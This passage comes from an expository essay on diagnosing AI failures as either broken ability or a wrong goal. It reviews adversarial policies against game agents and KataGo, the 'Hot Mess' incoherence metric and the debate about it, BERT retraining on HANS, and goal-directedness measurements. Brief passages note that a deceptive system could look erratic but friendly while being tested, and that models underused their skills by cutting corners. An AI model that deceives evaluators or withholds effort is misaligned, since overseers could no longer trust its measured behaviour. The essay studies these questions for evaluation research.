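Brown and Young also used the scores to check whether the agents' choices were coherent. They calculated scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object each agent would reach more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for about 90% of pairs. This is good evidence against a general breakdown, because the objects were in random places, and an agent that drifted into a corner would have reached both objects in a pair about equally often. But such an agent would produce mostly near-ties, so the share of pairs excluded matters too. The agents did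 not pursue most objects, and the scores can't show whether they failed to recognise an object or had not learned to go to it.

These results also suggest that the gem experiment's finding is less general. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things. Earlier training also mattered. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds, which would look like noise to someone who knew only about the training on crosses.

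### When the opponent is the strange input

Moving the coin changes only one object in the game. The changed screen contrast in Langosco and colleagues' slides caused a breakdown of ability because it corrupted everything the agent saw, including the hazards. An opponent can also cause a breakdown without interfering with the agent's sensors.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had received. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

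To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the readings of the blocker's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins when the runner sees it | Blocker's wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker completely restored the runner's play without retraining. This is stronger evidence that the runner's ability was intact than success after fine-tuning would be. But hiding a normal blocker made the runner play worse, because it could no longer react to the blocker's moves.

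Falling over serves no plausible goal, so this is a breakdown, but it also shows that the runner relies on the opponent's position, which helps in normal games and which an adversary can exploit. In a similar case from the sumo version of the game, the adversary would lose if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim, apparently still trying to win, fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it.

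The opponent's strangeness alone does not explain the runner's collapse. Gleave and colleagues tested a limp opponent and one that moved at random. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner, although they won as many as 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. The researchers also measured how unusual the victims' internal activity was, compared with games against a normal opponent. It was most unusual against the adversary, but only slightly less so against the random opponent, which usually lost. A tester who measured only how unfamiliar an input was to the network could not have predicted which opponent would defeat it.

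Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the retraining included no normal opponents, the runner forgot how to play against them. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries that beat the retrained runners, this time by lying down and tripping them. Hiding the opponent from the runner is a useful control because it can separate confusion from physical interference.

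*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ruled out physical interference by placing a simulated human and a robot on opposite sides of a road that neither could cross. The human learned that loitering near a corner made the robot freeze. The researchers treat this as a failure, but the robot could also be stopping out of caution, in case the human steps into the road. Checking whether it also freezes when the human stands elsewhere would help distinguish the two explanations.

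### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to KataGo, a Go program. The adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is superhuman. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it was not winning by playing well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

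For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, and it often changed its prediction only one move before losing the ring. This is evidence that its judgement failed, rather than that it had a wrong goal. If KataGo had pursued something other than victory, it could have given up the ring while correctly predicting defeat. Its predictions are also better evidence than the critic's estimates in CoinRun, because KataGo uses them to search for moves.

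Giving KataGo more time to search is another way to distinguish the two explanations. Looking further ahead should help a program with a wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively, while a program that misjudges positions should make fewer mistakes. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 72%. The drop fits the breakdown explanation, although the adversary still won most games.

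Another of Wang and colleagues' adversaries is harder to classify. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. KataGo lost on points because a few of the adversary's stones in its territory prevented that territory from counting. Human players usually agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and the pass could have been reasonable under that custom. KataGo may have misjudged the score, or it may have learned to play for a score that is counted slightly differently.

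Later work suggests that unfamiliarity does not fully explain KataGo's trouble with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions. A new adversary still beat one version in 56% of games when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained KataGo through nine rounds against improving adversaries. It learned to beat those adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched fewer positions per move. A Go program built on a vision transformer had the same weakness, which is evidence against convolutional networks being the cause. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks like a missing ability, because extensive extra training fixed particular versions of the attack without teaching the program to judge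 rings in general.

### Robot arms that repeat the old task

Similar tests now exist for models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect at a time of simulated tasks that these models normally perform well. One model, π0, fell from 94.2% success to 15.8% when the researchers moved the camera, and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Success also fell nearly to zero when the instruction named a different object, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, but in those episodes the models tended to carry out the original task. A success rate near zero can therefore reflect either a breakdown of ability or a model carrying out the wrong task.

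Fei and colleagues added two controls. When they left the instruction blank, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, so it had hardly been using the words there. When they replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero across the models they tested, so the models needed to see the scene and were not just replaying a fixed series of movements. By Shah and colleagues' definition, though, the soup case counts as a wrong goal only if the model could easily learn to follow the new instruction.

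Robotics papers from late 2026 look more closely at what information these policies use. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy whose input includes object positions. Changing those positions altered its behaviour even in the original layouts, which is direct evidence that it acts on them. *Grounded Action Model* (2026) reports success rates of 88%, 50% and 16% on three groups of tasks with new targets, but these rates don't show how the remaining attempts failed. *Leap-VLA* (2026) examines individual episodes. When the researchers changed the instruction, the arm typically went back to the task it had learned in training. When they dimmed the lights, it reached for the right bowl and, in one episode, knocked it down beside the plate.

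## Repeated trials: consistent error and scatter

One way to find out why a robot arm failed is to run the episode again several times. If the arm reaches for the alphabet soup every time someone asks for tomato sauce, it is probably carrying out the task it learned in training. If it freezes on one attempt, drops the can on the next and reaches past it on the third, its abilities have probably failed, because pursuing a goal would usually lead to the same wrong result each time. This rule of thumb is useful, but a breakdown can also produce consistent errors, and an arm pursuing a goal can produce scattered ones.

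Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement for language models. The title comes from an earlier essay by one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which suggested that more intelligent systems behave less coherently. If so, advanced AI might fail by being a "hot mess" more often than by pursuing one wrong goal. The essay's evidence was a survey of 15 people. Some ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and others ranked them by how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Because these rankings are opinions, the later paper measured errors directly.

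### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Write each answer as a list $f$ with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option (a "one-hot" answer), and write the correct answer $y$ the same way. The average of the model's answers, $\bar f$, is then the share of attempts that went to each option. The average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one splits exactly into two parts:

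$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Squared bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the correct one. Variance is how far individual answers typically fall from that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. For a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

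With one-hot answers, the error is twice the share of wrong answers, because a wrong answer differs from the correct one in two places. The variance is 1 minus the sum of the options' squared shares. The table shows three cases for a question with four options, where A is correct.

| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
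| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 60% of the time, the rest spread evenly | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

Uniform guessing is a very clear case of scatter, but it scores 0.5 instead of 1 because the guesser's average answer is far from A, and that distance counts as bias. The model in the last row is more accurate than the guesser and gets a higher score. Error-incoherence is therefore not a scale from "wrong goal" to "breakdown", because greater accuracy also raises it.

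The effect is strongest when a model gives only two answers, the right one and one particular wrong one. If it is right with probability $p$, the variance is $2p(1-p)$ and the error is $2(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. Such a model scores 0.9 if it is right 90% of the time, even though all its errors are identical. A tester looking for a wrong goal that appears only occasionally should therefore also check how often the wrong answers agree.

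### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models current in the summer of 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They used difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software problems from GitHub, and safety questions on subjects such as the model being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For the software problems, they recorded which tests each attempt's code passed and compared that with passing all of them. For the main multiple-choice results, they used a version of the decomposition based on logarithms of probabilities, and report similar patterns with squared error.

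On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Questions that prompt longer reasoning are also harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. This does not prove that long reasoning causes scatter. A model may reason for longer on the attempts where it is wavering, and a long argument can perhaps reach more of the available answers than a short one. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

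On easy general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence fell as Qwen3 models got larger. It rose with size on the hardest questions, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

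*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding about size. In the logarithmic version, the average answer is a geometric mean, which puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer when the attempts are single letters. If that answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and the whole error counts as variance. A model that is right on 8 attempts out of 9 scores 1.0, while one that gives the same wrong answer on 8 out of 9 scores 0.125. A model that guesses evenly among three options scores 0.94, whereas the squared-error version gives it 0.5. As models improve, they answer more questions correctly on most attempts, so their score can rise even if they change their answers less often.

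Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two attempts at one question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three model families. Both results can be true, because a larger model may scatter less overall while scatter makes up a bigger share of its remaining errors. The link with accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, where accuracy also improved. But anyone who reports error-incoherence should also report the variance.

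### The dispute about future failures

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of pursuing a stable wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, the researchers compare such failures to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

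In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argued that the experiments do not support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by the paper's measure, but its errors would be tiny, and the ratio gives no reason to think it would avoid harmful goals. A broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM added that a deceptive system could look erratic but friendly while anyone was measuring it.

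Sohl-Dickstein conceded the point about the broken model, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. If most of a model's error is variance, its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies or over time, which Sohl-Dickstein considers a much better situation. Sohl-Dickstein also trusts measured trends in small systems more than thought experiments about superintelligent ones, and thinks a deceptive system fits the framework because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That last reply works only if the unwanted outcome occurs during the measurement, because a system that behaves well in every test makes no errors there to divide into bias and variance.

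Another of the paper's co-authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

A commenter on RobertM's post gave a better defence of the inference than the paper does. If a system becomes very good at achieving things in general before training has settled what it should achieve, it will usually identify the best action for whatever goal it has and take it. Its failures should then be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent that kept running right. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of system. The commenter thought a well-calibrated conclusion would call the evidence "extremely weak", which seems right. The tasks all had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of them involved a badly chosen training objective. They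 worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve.

### Why consistency cannot settle the diagnosis

A default output is consistent, as when the classifier answers "cat" to every picture it can't recognise. The coding test has the same problem. If an agent ran out of time or messages, Hägele and colleagues recorded every test as unchanged. An agent that got lost in a different way on each attempt, but always ran out of time, would have the same record every time, so its variance would be zero and all its error would count as bias.

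Real agents also repeat their failures. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared repeated runs of language model agents on the same tasks. On one measure of agreement, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40, so the failures were less alike than the successes but far from random. An agent stuck on an unworkable plan may repeat it either because it wants the result or because it can't find another plan.

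A system with a goal may have good reason to vary what it does. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who wants to win against a skilled opponent should choose each move with probability one third. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests language models on a game based on an old Chinese horse-racing story, in which the best strategy is to be as unpredictable as possible. A tester who recorded only the moves would see scatter in the best players. Behavior can also vary when there are several ways to reach a goal. For example, an agent that wants to reach a certain square may take a different path each time.

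It therefore helps to measure results and methods separately, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their score for consistency of outcomes is $(2\hat p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails, even if it fails in a different way each time. They compare the sequences of actions separately. Reaching the same specific wrong result by several different routes is better evidence of a goal than repeating a single path exactly, unless a confused agent would end up at that result anyway.

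Graham and colleagues point out that a coherent model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They cite an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it every time. Unnatural inputs are especially likely to be ambiguous, so a model that sometimes calls the elephant-skinned cat a cat and sometimes an elephant may have no trouble recognising either animal.

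For the same kind of picture, error-incoherence depends on which answer the tester counts as correct. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 such pictures "elephant" and 10 "cat". If "cat" is correct, the error is 1.8, the variance is 0.18 and the error-incoherence is 0.1. If "elephant" is correct, the variance is still 0.18 but the error falls to 0.2, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a target, and they chose tasks with agreed answers for this reason, but a cue-conflict picture has no agreed answer. Even with a clear target, bias shows only that a model misses it in a consistent direction, which could be due to a wrong goal or, as RobertM objected, a lack of ability.

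### What a tester can repeat

The results of repeated trials mean different things depending on whether the tester runs the same system again on the same input, uses different versions of the same edit, or retrains the system.

Running the system again on the same input shows how much its output depends on chance. This is informative for a language model that picks its words partly at random. An ordinary image classifier gives the same picture the same label every time, so repeating the trial adds no information.

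Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that its supposed personality or goal isn't stable. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and used another model to sort the answers to each question into incompatible positions. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4, and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Other researchers had treated this kind of model as an example of broad misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had also lost 16 percentage points on a mathematics test, so its contradictions may partly reflect damaged ability.

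Another of their models had no such loss. Its fine-tuning data matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and when asked who it was, it often answered with something like "the chancellor of Germany". It was equally likely to give Hitler as the answer when the user asked "Who am I?", so its answers about itself are weaker evidence of a persona than they seem. Repeating the original question could not have revealed this, because the model might have given the same answer every time.

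Varying the edit shows which part of the input the behaviour depends on, as with the different fill colours for hidden parts of a picture. For the elephant-skinned cat, a tester might use other cats, other patches of skin and other repainting software. If the label stays "elephant" throughout, the classifier is probably responding to the skin, unless "elephant" is its default output.

Graham and colleagues give a way to separate this kind of variation from chance. They asked 20 questions in three framings each, for example with a promised tip, with a threat or with neither, and took 20 samples per framing. If $G$ is the position a response takes and $V$ is the framing, the total spread of the responses, measured as entropy, is

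$$H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G \mid V)$$

The first term on the right is the variation associated with the framing, and the second is the scatter within a framing. A model that always said yes when promised a tip and always said no when threatened would have no scatter within either framing, although its pooled answers would look inconsistent. In the models that varied appreciably, scatter within a framing was several times larger than the effect of the framing, so most of their inconsistency was not a response to the framing.

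Hägele and colleagues did not make this separation in their main results for science and general-knowledge questions. Their 30 attempts used ten sets of worked examples, with three samples for each set, so some of what they count as variance may be a predictable response to the examples.

More demanding variations change the options themselves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) systematically altered the forced choices that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models have stable values. The results suggest that the earlier work overstated how coherent those values are, although models with time to reason were more coherent. Agents can also behave less consistently across tasks than within one. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) scored how similar a coding agent's runs were, with 1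 meaning the same pattern of behaviour. An agent built on the largest Llama model scored 0.35 for repeated attempts at one task and 0.07 across its runs on all tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. The contrast depends heavily on how they represented behaviour, since the large gap between the two groups of agents disappeared when they compared the raw features of the runs.

Retraining the system shows whether a behaviour comes from the training method and data or from chance in a single run. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on six speech-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar kinds of recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. Copies of the language model BERT also diverged on unfamiliar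 inputs.

Copies can disagree even when none of them has broken down. In the mazes with red doors, one copy might learn to seek doors and another to seek red things. Each would pursue its own goal consistently, and their behavior would look like scatter only when the copies were compared. Model size may also affect how much copies disagree. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that copies of a language model become more alike early in training and then diverge. Larger models later converge again, but smaller ones never do.

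Agreement between copies can reveal a systematic error. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine small language models at a stage of training where they did worse than chance on a choice between two answers, averaging 27.7% correct when guessing would give 50%. Three of the models differed in random seed, three in the order of the data and three in starting parameters. Replacing the second occurrence of a repeated name in the input shifted all nine towards the right answer. Lost information is a poor explanation for a score so far below chance, and the shift after the edit shows that the repeated name contributed to the error.

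Retraining can also distinguish a stable habit from an unstable ability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training the same model three times, changing only the seed. All three copies always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A tester with only one copy could have mistaken the missing answer lines for a fixed trait of the method.

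These kinds of repetition are most useful together. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a fully crossed design, in which several models rate the same material with several prompts, and estimates how much of the variation in error comes from each factor and from their interactions. For an unnatural input, a tester could run models from five training runs on ten versions of the edit and sample each pairing 20 times, for 1,000 trials in all. If one model gives the same wrong answer across all ten versions and the other four do not, that model has probably learned something the others have not. If all five give the same answer, even when the tested cue is removed, a shared default is more likely.

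## Checking whether the needed ability is still there

A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run may lack an ability the task needs, or it may have the ability and not use it. To find out which, a tester has to measure the ability separately from the behaviour that looked odd. The tester can give the model a little extra training and see how fast it improves, test the parts of the task one at a time, or change the input without making the task easier or harder.

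### Retraining on a few hundred sentences

The best-documented retraining test involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is outdated, so its scores don't show what current models can do, but the experiments on it still show the method clearly.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, using MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by online workers. It then got about 84% of new pairs from the same collection right. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that such models were taking a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In MNLI's training pairs, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a model could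 handle them with a separate rule about negation.

To test for the shortcut, the researchers used 30 templates to generate HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence always contains every word of the second. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some pairs target narrower versions of the shortcut. One version accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, wrongly inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". Another accepts any complete clause, wrongly inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The researchers chose nouns and verbs that made sense in either order, and verbs that MNLI had used at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore unlikely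 to explain failure on HANS.

BERT was almost always right when the answer was "yes". When the answer was "no", it scored far below 50%, and it got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. A model that couldn't understand the sentences and guessed would have scored about 50% on both kinds of pair.

A constant "yes" could also be a default output. Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so HANS alone cannot distinguish a rule about overlap from a general tendency to answer "yes" to sentences in this style. Other researchers lowered the overlap in ordinary pairs by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence. They also found signs of the shortcut, which is evidence against a default. A more direct check would be to add a new noun to a HANS pair, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the banker". A model that relies on overlap should answer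 "no" to this pair.

McCoy and colleagues also gave some of the pairs to 95 online workers, who got 76% right (75% when the answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no"). The sentences were hard for them, but they made mistakes about equally often for both answers, whereas nearly all of BERT's mistakes were on one answer.

The researchers doubted that BERT lacked the grammar. An earlier study had found that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object, and fine-tuning on a fairly small collection was unlikely to have erased that ability. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, but so did two older models whose only other training was on MNLI. The added pairs were evidently enough to teach the skill to a model without BERT's background, so BERT's success does not show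 that it already had the skill. Retraining can show that a model already had a skill only if the extra training is too small to teach it from scratch.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested two explanations for BERT's failure in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. BERT might lack the grammatical information, or it might extract the information but not connect it to this task, because MNLI has so few examples where grammar matters. If the connection was missing, training on a few examples of one construction should be enough to fix it, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If the information was missing, BERT would have to learn each construction separately, from many more examples.

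They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. One added pair was "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs; 405 is about 0.1% of the training set. Accuracy on HANS's own subject-object swaps rose from 19% to 53% with the smallest set and to 100% with the other two. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84%.

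The other constructions are the better test because the added pairs contained no deliberate examples of them. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after training with the largest set. The last column averages the two before it, which is a useful check because a model that always gives the same answer would score 50% there.

| Type of sentence | Right when the answer is "no" | Right when the answer is "yes" | Average |
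|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses | 33% → 83% | 99% → 89% | 66% → 86% |
| Prepositional phrases | 41% → 89% | 100% → 86% | 71% → 88% |
| Conjunctions | 45% → 81% | 83% → 66% | 64% → 74% |
| Passives | 1% → 13% | 100% → 67% | 51% → 40% |
| All word-overlap pairs | 28% → 73% | 96% → 77% | 62% → 75% |

The headline gain, from 28% to 73%, is partly due to the model becoming more likely to answer "no". The average rose by 13 points, a smaller but real improvement. It rose by 20 points for relative clauses and fell for passives. The retrained models answered "no" to passives more often, but they were worse than before at identifying which ones called for that answer.

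Min and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly had the grammatical information but had not connected it to the task, though it may have lacked the information for passives. As a control, they added pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels. This did not help, so the improvement did not come just from seeing odd word orders.

Shah and colleagues propose that a model has an ability if it can quickly be tuned to use it. By that definition, BERT could handle relative clauses but apparently not passives. On the original HANS test, it had wrongly answered "yes" in both cases.

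A single retrained copy would be weak evidence for any of this. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs, but between 0% and 66% on subject-object swaps. A tester who retrained one copy with a few extra examples and saw a jump from 10% to 60% could have got the same jump by shuffling the original data. To guard against this, Min and colleagues trained 15 copies with each size of their best set of extra examples and compared them with the 100 ordinary copies.

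The spread is also evidence about ability. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained network, so they had the same grammatical information to draw on, and chance in fine-tuning affected how much of it they used. No copy scored above 4% on passives, which is consistent with having little information to draw on there. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that relied on word overlap had settled into separate regions of weight space. They had apparently learned different solutions, rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

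Researchers still use HANS to test remedies for shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with ordinary training averaged 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs where the answer is "no", with a spread of 9.8 points between runs.

### Predicting a score from its parts

Retraining changes the model under study, and it is hard to say how much retraining is too much. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested models without retraining them. They measured each skill that a task needs, calculated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task, and compared this with how well the model actually did.

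Their measure of goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average score over many attempts at the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average from choosing every action at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the best average the model could get with its skills. A model that makes full use of its skills scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

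In one task, a model has three, four or five toy blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. The sensible approach is to measure every block several times and average the readings.

This task depends on estimating heights, so the researchers also gave each model that job alone and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower. Each simulation added an error drawn from the model's own record to the true height of each block, stacked the two blocks with the largest estimates, and recorded the tower's true height. The average of these heights is what the model should achieve if it estimates as accurately as it did when estimating was its only task.

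Suppose there are four blocks. Two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If the simulation predicts 16.8 cm for a model and its real towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is $(16.2-15)/(16.8-15) = 0.67$. For a model that is worse at measuring, the predicted and actual heights might both be 16.2 cm. It would score 1, although its towers are no taller than the first model's.

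The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, to build such towers while random events interfered with the model's actions, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since replaced. Most did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls could be due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

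The shortfall was clearest in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking more. The towers it built were not the best available.

#### Unused skill or trouble combining skills?

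A model might do each subtask well and still fail the whole task because it cannot organise the subtasks. None of the subtasks measures that ability, so the formula would count its absence as a lack of goal-directedness.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the models understand how the parts fit together. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though on three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To check whether the models did worse on the full task simply because its text is longer, they led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length is not the main explanation, although it seemed to affect Gemini 1.5 Flash.

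This control doesn't show whether the model could organise the work itself, because the researchers did that for it. They told the model which block to measure next, and each measurement was again a separate task. Both a model that was bad at keeping track of several jobs and one that had been cutting corners would improve under these conditions.

Other evidence suggests that at least some skill went unused. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, they got worse. Encouragement is very unlikely to have taught the model to measure. But the improved towers were still well below what the simulation predicted, so encouragement closed only part of the gap. The Gemini 1.5 Pro transcript is stronger evidence, though only for that one run, because the model named the right method and then did something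 else. A further test would be to tell the model to measure every block ten times during the full task. If it then built the predicted towers, that would show it could combine the skills when told how much effort to spend.

The estimate of ability can also be wrong. If a model cuts corners on the subtasks too, its measured skill will be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. The researchers excluded attempts that did not finish within about 100 steps. These were rare for the larger models, but an unfinished attempt may be the kind of breakdown a tester wants to count.

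A low score does not show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, and either habit would conflict with taking many readings. A negative score is more informative, because lost skill alone would normally bring a score down only to about zero, so a lower score must have another cause. For example, the sphere agent that followed a bad guide did far worse than random moves, so its goal-directedness towards visiting the spheres in order would be negative.

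To use this method on an unnatural input, a tester would have to run the subtasks on the same kind of input. Suppose someone replaces the block names with long strings of symbols and the model builds worse towers. If the skill scores were measured with blocks called a, b and c, the formula will show a loss of goal-directedness even if the model is just mixing up the names.

### Changing the input without making the task harder

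If an edit makes a task harder, we should expect some drop in performance, so the tester learns little from it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore used edits that keep the difficulty fixed. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mazes drawn in text characters. The model saw the whole maze and chose one step at a time, and it was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes with only one route between any two points.

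The model did worse in larger and denser mazes. The researchers then made four new versions of each of 300 mazes by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (turning its rows into columns), and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes alters the maze's size, the number of walls or the length of the shortest route, so a model that really finds its way should do equally well. By contrast, the sphere agent broke down completely when its view was flipped, even though its world was just as easy to navigate.

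GPT-OSS-20B showed no statistically significant change in how often it reached the goal or in the share of its steps that were optimal. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance alone, ranged from 0.18 to 0.95, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of a particular layout.

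This conclusion may be too strong, because comparing averages can hide a bias. Suppose an agent can only find goals to its right, and the goal is on the right in half of 300 random mazes. It solves those 150 mazes. When the mazes are reflected left to right, it fails those and solves the other 150, so its success rate stays the same. GPT-OSS-20B did too well overall to have such a crude bias, but a milder one could go unnoticed if the original mazes favoured no direction. It would be better to compare each maze with its own reflection and test whether the results differ more than they do between two sets of runs on the original.

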